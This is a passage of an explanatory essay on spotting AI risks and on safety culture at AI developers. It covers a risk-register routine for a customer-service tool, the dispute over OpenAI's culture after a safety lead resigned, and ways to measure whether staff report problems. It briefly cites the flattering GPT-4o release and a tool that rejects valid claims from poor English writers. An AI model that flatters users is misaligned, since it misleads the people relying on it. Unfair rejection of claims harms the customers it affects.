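| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Could staff see the tool as a threat to their jobs? | Call-centre workers stop reporting its mistakes because they hope it will fail |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | Could it take the easy tasks and leave people only the hard ones? | Staff deal with angry customers all day and start to resign |
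| Ethics | How quickly would anyone notice a harm? | For a year, nobody sees that it rejects more valid claims written in poor English |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | Could anyone suffer from losing access to a person? | A customer who can't type has no way to return a parcel |

The toolkit then sets out a routine in which a group of people with different jobs lists the risks, ranks them, assigns safeguards and keeps reviewing them. The Assist team interviewed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts. It listed more than 100 hypothetical risks and narrowed them to 33 priorities. Each member took charge of one category to make accountability clear. The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight, which gives people a regular occasion to raise anything they have noticed, including vague worries and risks in someone else's category.

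Government Communications also warns against relying on a human reviewer who lacks the expertise, the time or the authority to challenge the tool. The shop's approver, who takes 40 seconds, doesn't have enough time to do so.

The toolkit acknowledges that any new technology brings "unknown unknowns", but it doesn't report how many problems the meetings caught or missed. The only support for its approach is that it seems plausible and that one team tried it with an office tool. The team also downgraded some risks that it felt had not materialised, which is sensible with 100 risks to watch. But if a downgraded risk had come close to causing harm and only luck had prevented it, the team could have repeated the mistake in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

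### The dispute over OpenAI's culture

The public evidence about culture inside the leading AI developers comes mostly from former employees and the companies' replies. David Robinson left OpenAI in September 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson told the interviewer Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken", in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

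Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale is growing as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson wants AI companies to work more like aviation and nuclear power, with several layers of safeguards, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. Robinson described colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices while the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

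A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this reply concerns technical controls, whereas Robinson complained about habits. But Robinson also asked for layers of safeguards, so better controls would meet part of the complaint.

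The argument about trial and error is strong where a single failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI could learn from the flattering GPT-4o because it could withdraw the model within a day or so, which wouldn't be possible with a pathogen. The comparison with older industries is weaker. The aviation industry learned much of what it knows from crashes, and engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large language model. A developer that released nothing would also learn little about how people use its models. These points favour small, reversible releases, but someone still has to notice what goes wrong.

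Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the dispute involved their work with an outside evaluation organisation, and that all three had publicly expressed concern about AI risks. They accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed them over their handling of sensitive material, not for reporting safety problems. The public statements don't establish who is right. Either way, colleagues who are unsure may become more careful about what they tell outside testers. A company could reduce that caution by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence behind such dismissals.

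Earlier disputes are just as hard to interpret. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a report on problems with OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. The Next Web lists three safety-related teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of them, wrote on leaving that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But closing a team doesn't prove neglect. Safety researchers who work alongside product staff may have more influence over a launch, though they may also find it harder to oppose one.

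### Whether anyone can measure it

These accounts can't show how many of OpenAI's staff agree with Robinson, or whether its rivals are any better. People who resign in protest are unusual, and those who stay have careers and shares to protect. An independent body could put the same anonymous questions to employees at every large developer. American hospitals have had a similar questionnaire, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, since 2004. Questions about events would be the most useful, because they are harder to answer with a slogan than questions about whether the company values safety. For example, employees could say whether they had seen anything worrying in the past six months, whom they told and what changed.

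Critics object that culture is hard to measure and that organisations can easily claim to have a good one. Edmondson's hospital research supports them, because a rise in reports could mean that there is more danger or that staff are more candid about it. Once executives reward a particular number, staff can also find ways to produce it.

Some checks are harder to fake. A company can compare what its staff reported with what an independent search of the records finds. If the search finds 50 failures that employees had seen, and they had reported only ten of them, the reporting rate is 20 per cent. The company can also send a practice report through its reporting channels, as many firms do with fake phishing emails, and time how long it takes to reach someone who could stop a release. Neither check would reveal failures that nobody noticed.

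### Pressure to launch

The objection that competition can override culture is harder to answer. A developer that holds a model back for a month may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that such pressure can override culture without anyone deciding to take a reckless risk. Years before the final launch decision, schedules and budgets had shaped what people there accepted as normal. Staff in that position may sincerely describe themselves as careful, so a survey of them could be falsely reassuring.

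OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company can hold back a model despite commercial pressure. But an engineer with only a vague worry is easier to overrule than one with bad test results, especially in the week of a launch. A company can prepare for this by deciding months earlier who may stop a release, and by making sure nobody's bonus depends on the launch date.

Individual companies can do only a limited amount, because each bears the burden of its own caution. Outside audits and deadlines for reporting incidents spread that burden when they bind every competitor. Robinson argues that new rules and laws are not enough, which is probably right, since a reporting deadline only helps once someone recognises that there is something to report.

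### Why the register and the habits need each other

Staff supply information that formal methods can't generate. A HAZOP on the refund assistant depends on what people will say in front of the manager who chose the assistant. If a warehouse worker knows that parcels often arrive with the wrong labels but stays silent, the team won't learn it from the guide words. People who use a system every day also see failures that nobody included in its description.

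Formal risk identification also helps people who notice problems by giving them somewhere to report a concern and sometimes a name for it. If OpenAI had already been measuring sycophancy in April 2025, the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o could have cited a measurement.

Formal risk processes and informal noticing can also weaken each other. Staff who see a long register may assume that somebody has already considered their worry. A close-knit team may solve problems in conversation and leave no record for its successors. A simple precaution is to note beside each register entry how the organisation learned of the risk. If, after a year, every entry comes from a planned exercise, either the exercises caught everything or people have stopped speaking up, and a manager should find out which. If nearly all the entries come from people who happened to notice something, the planned exercises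 probably cover the wrong areas.
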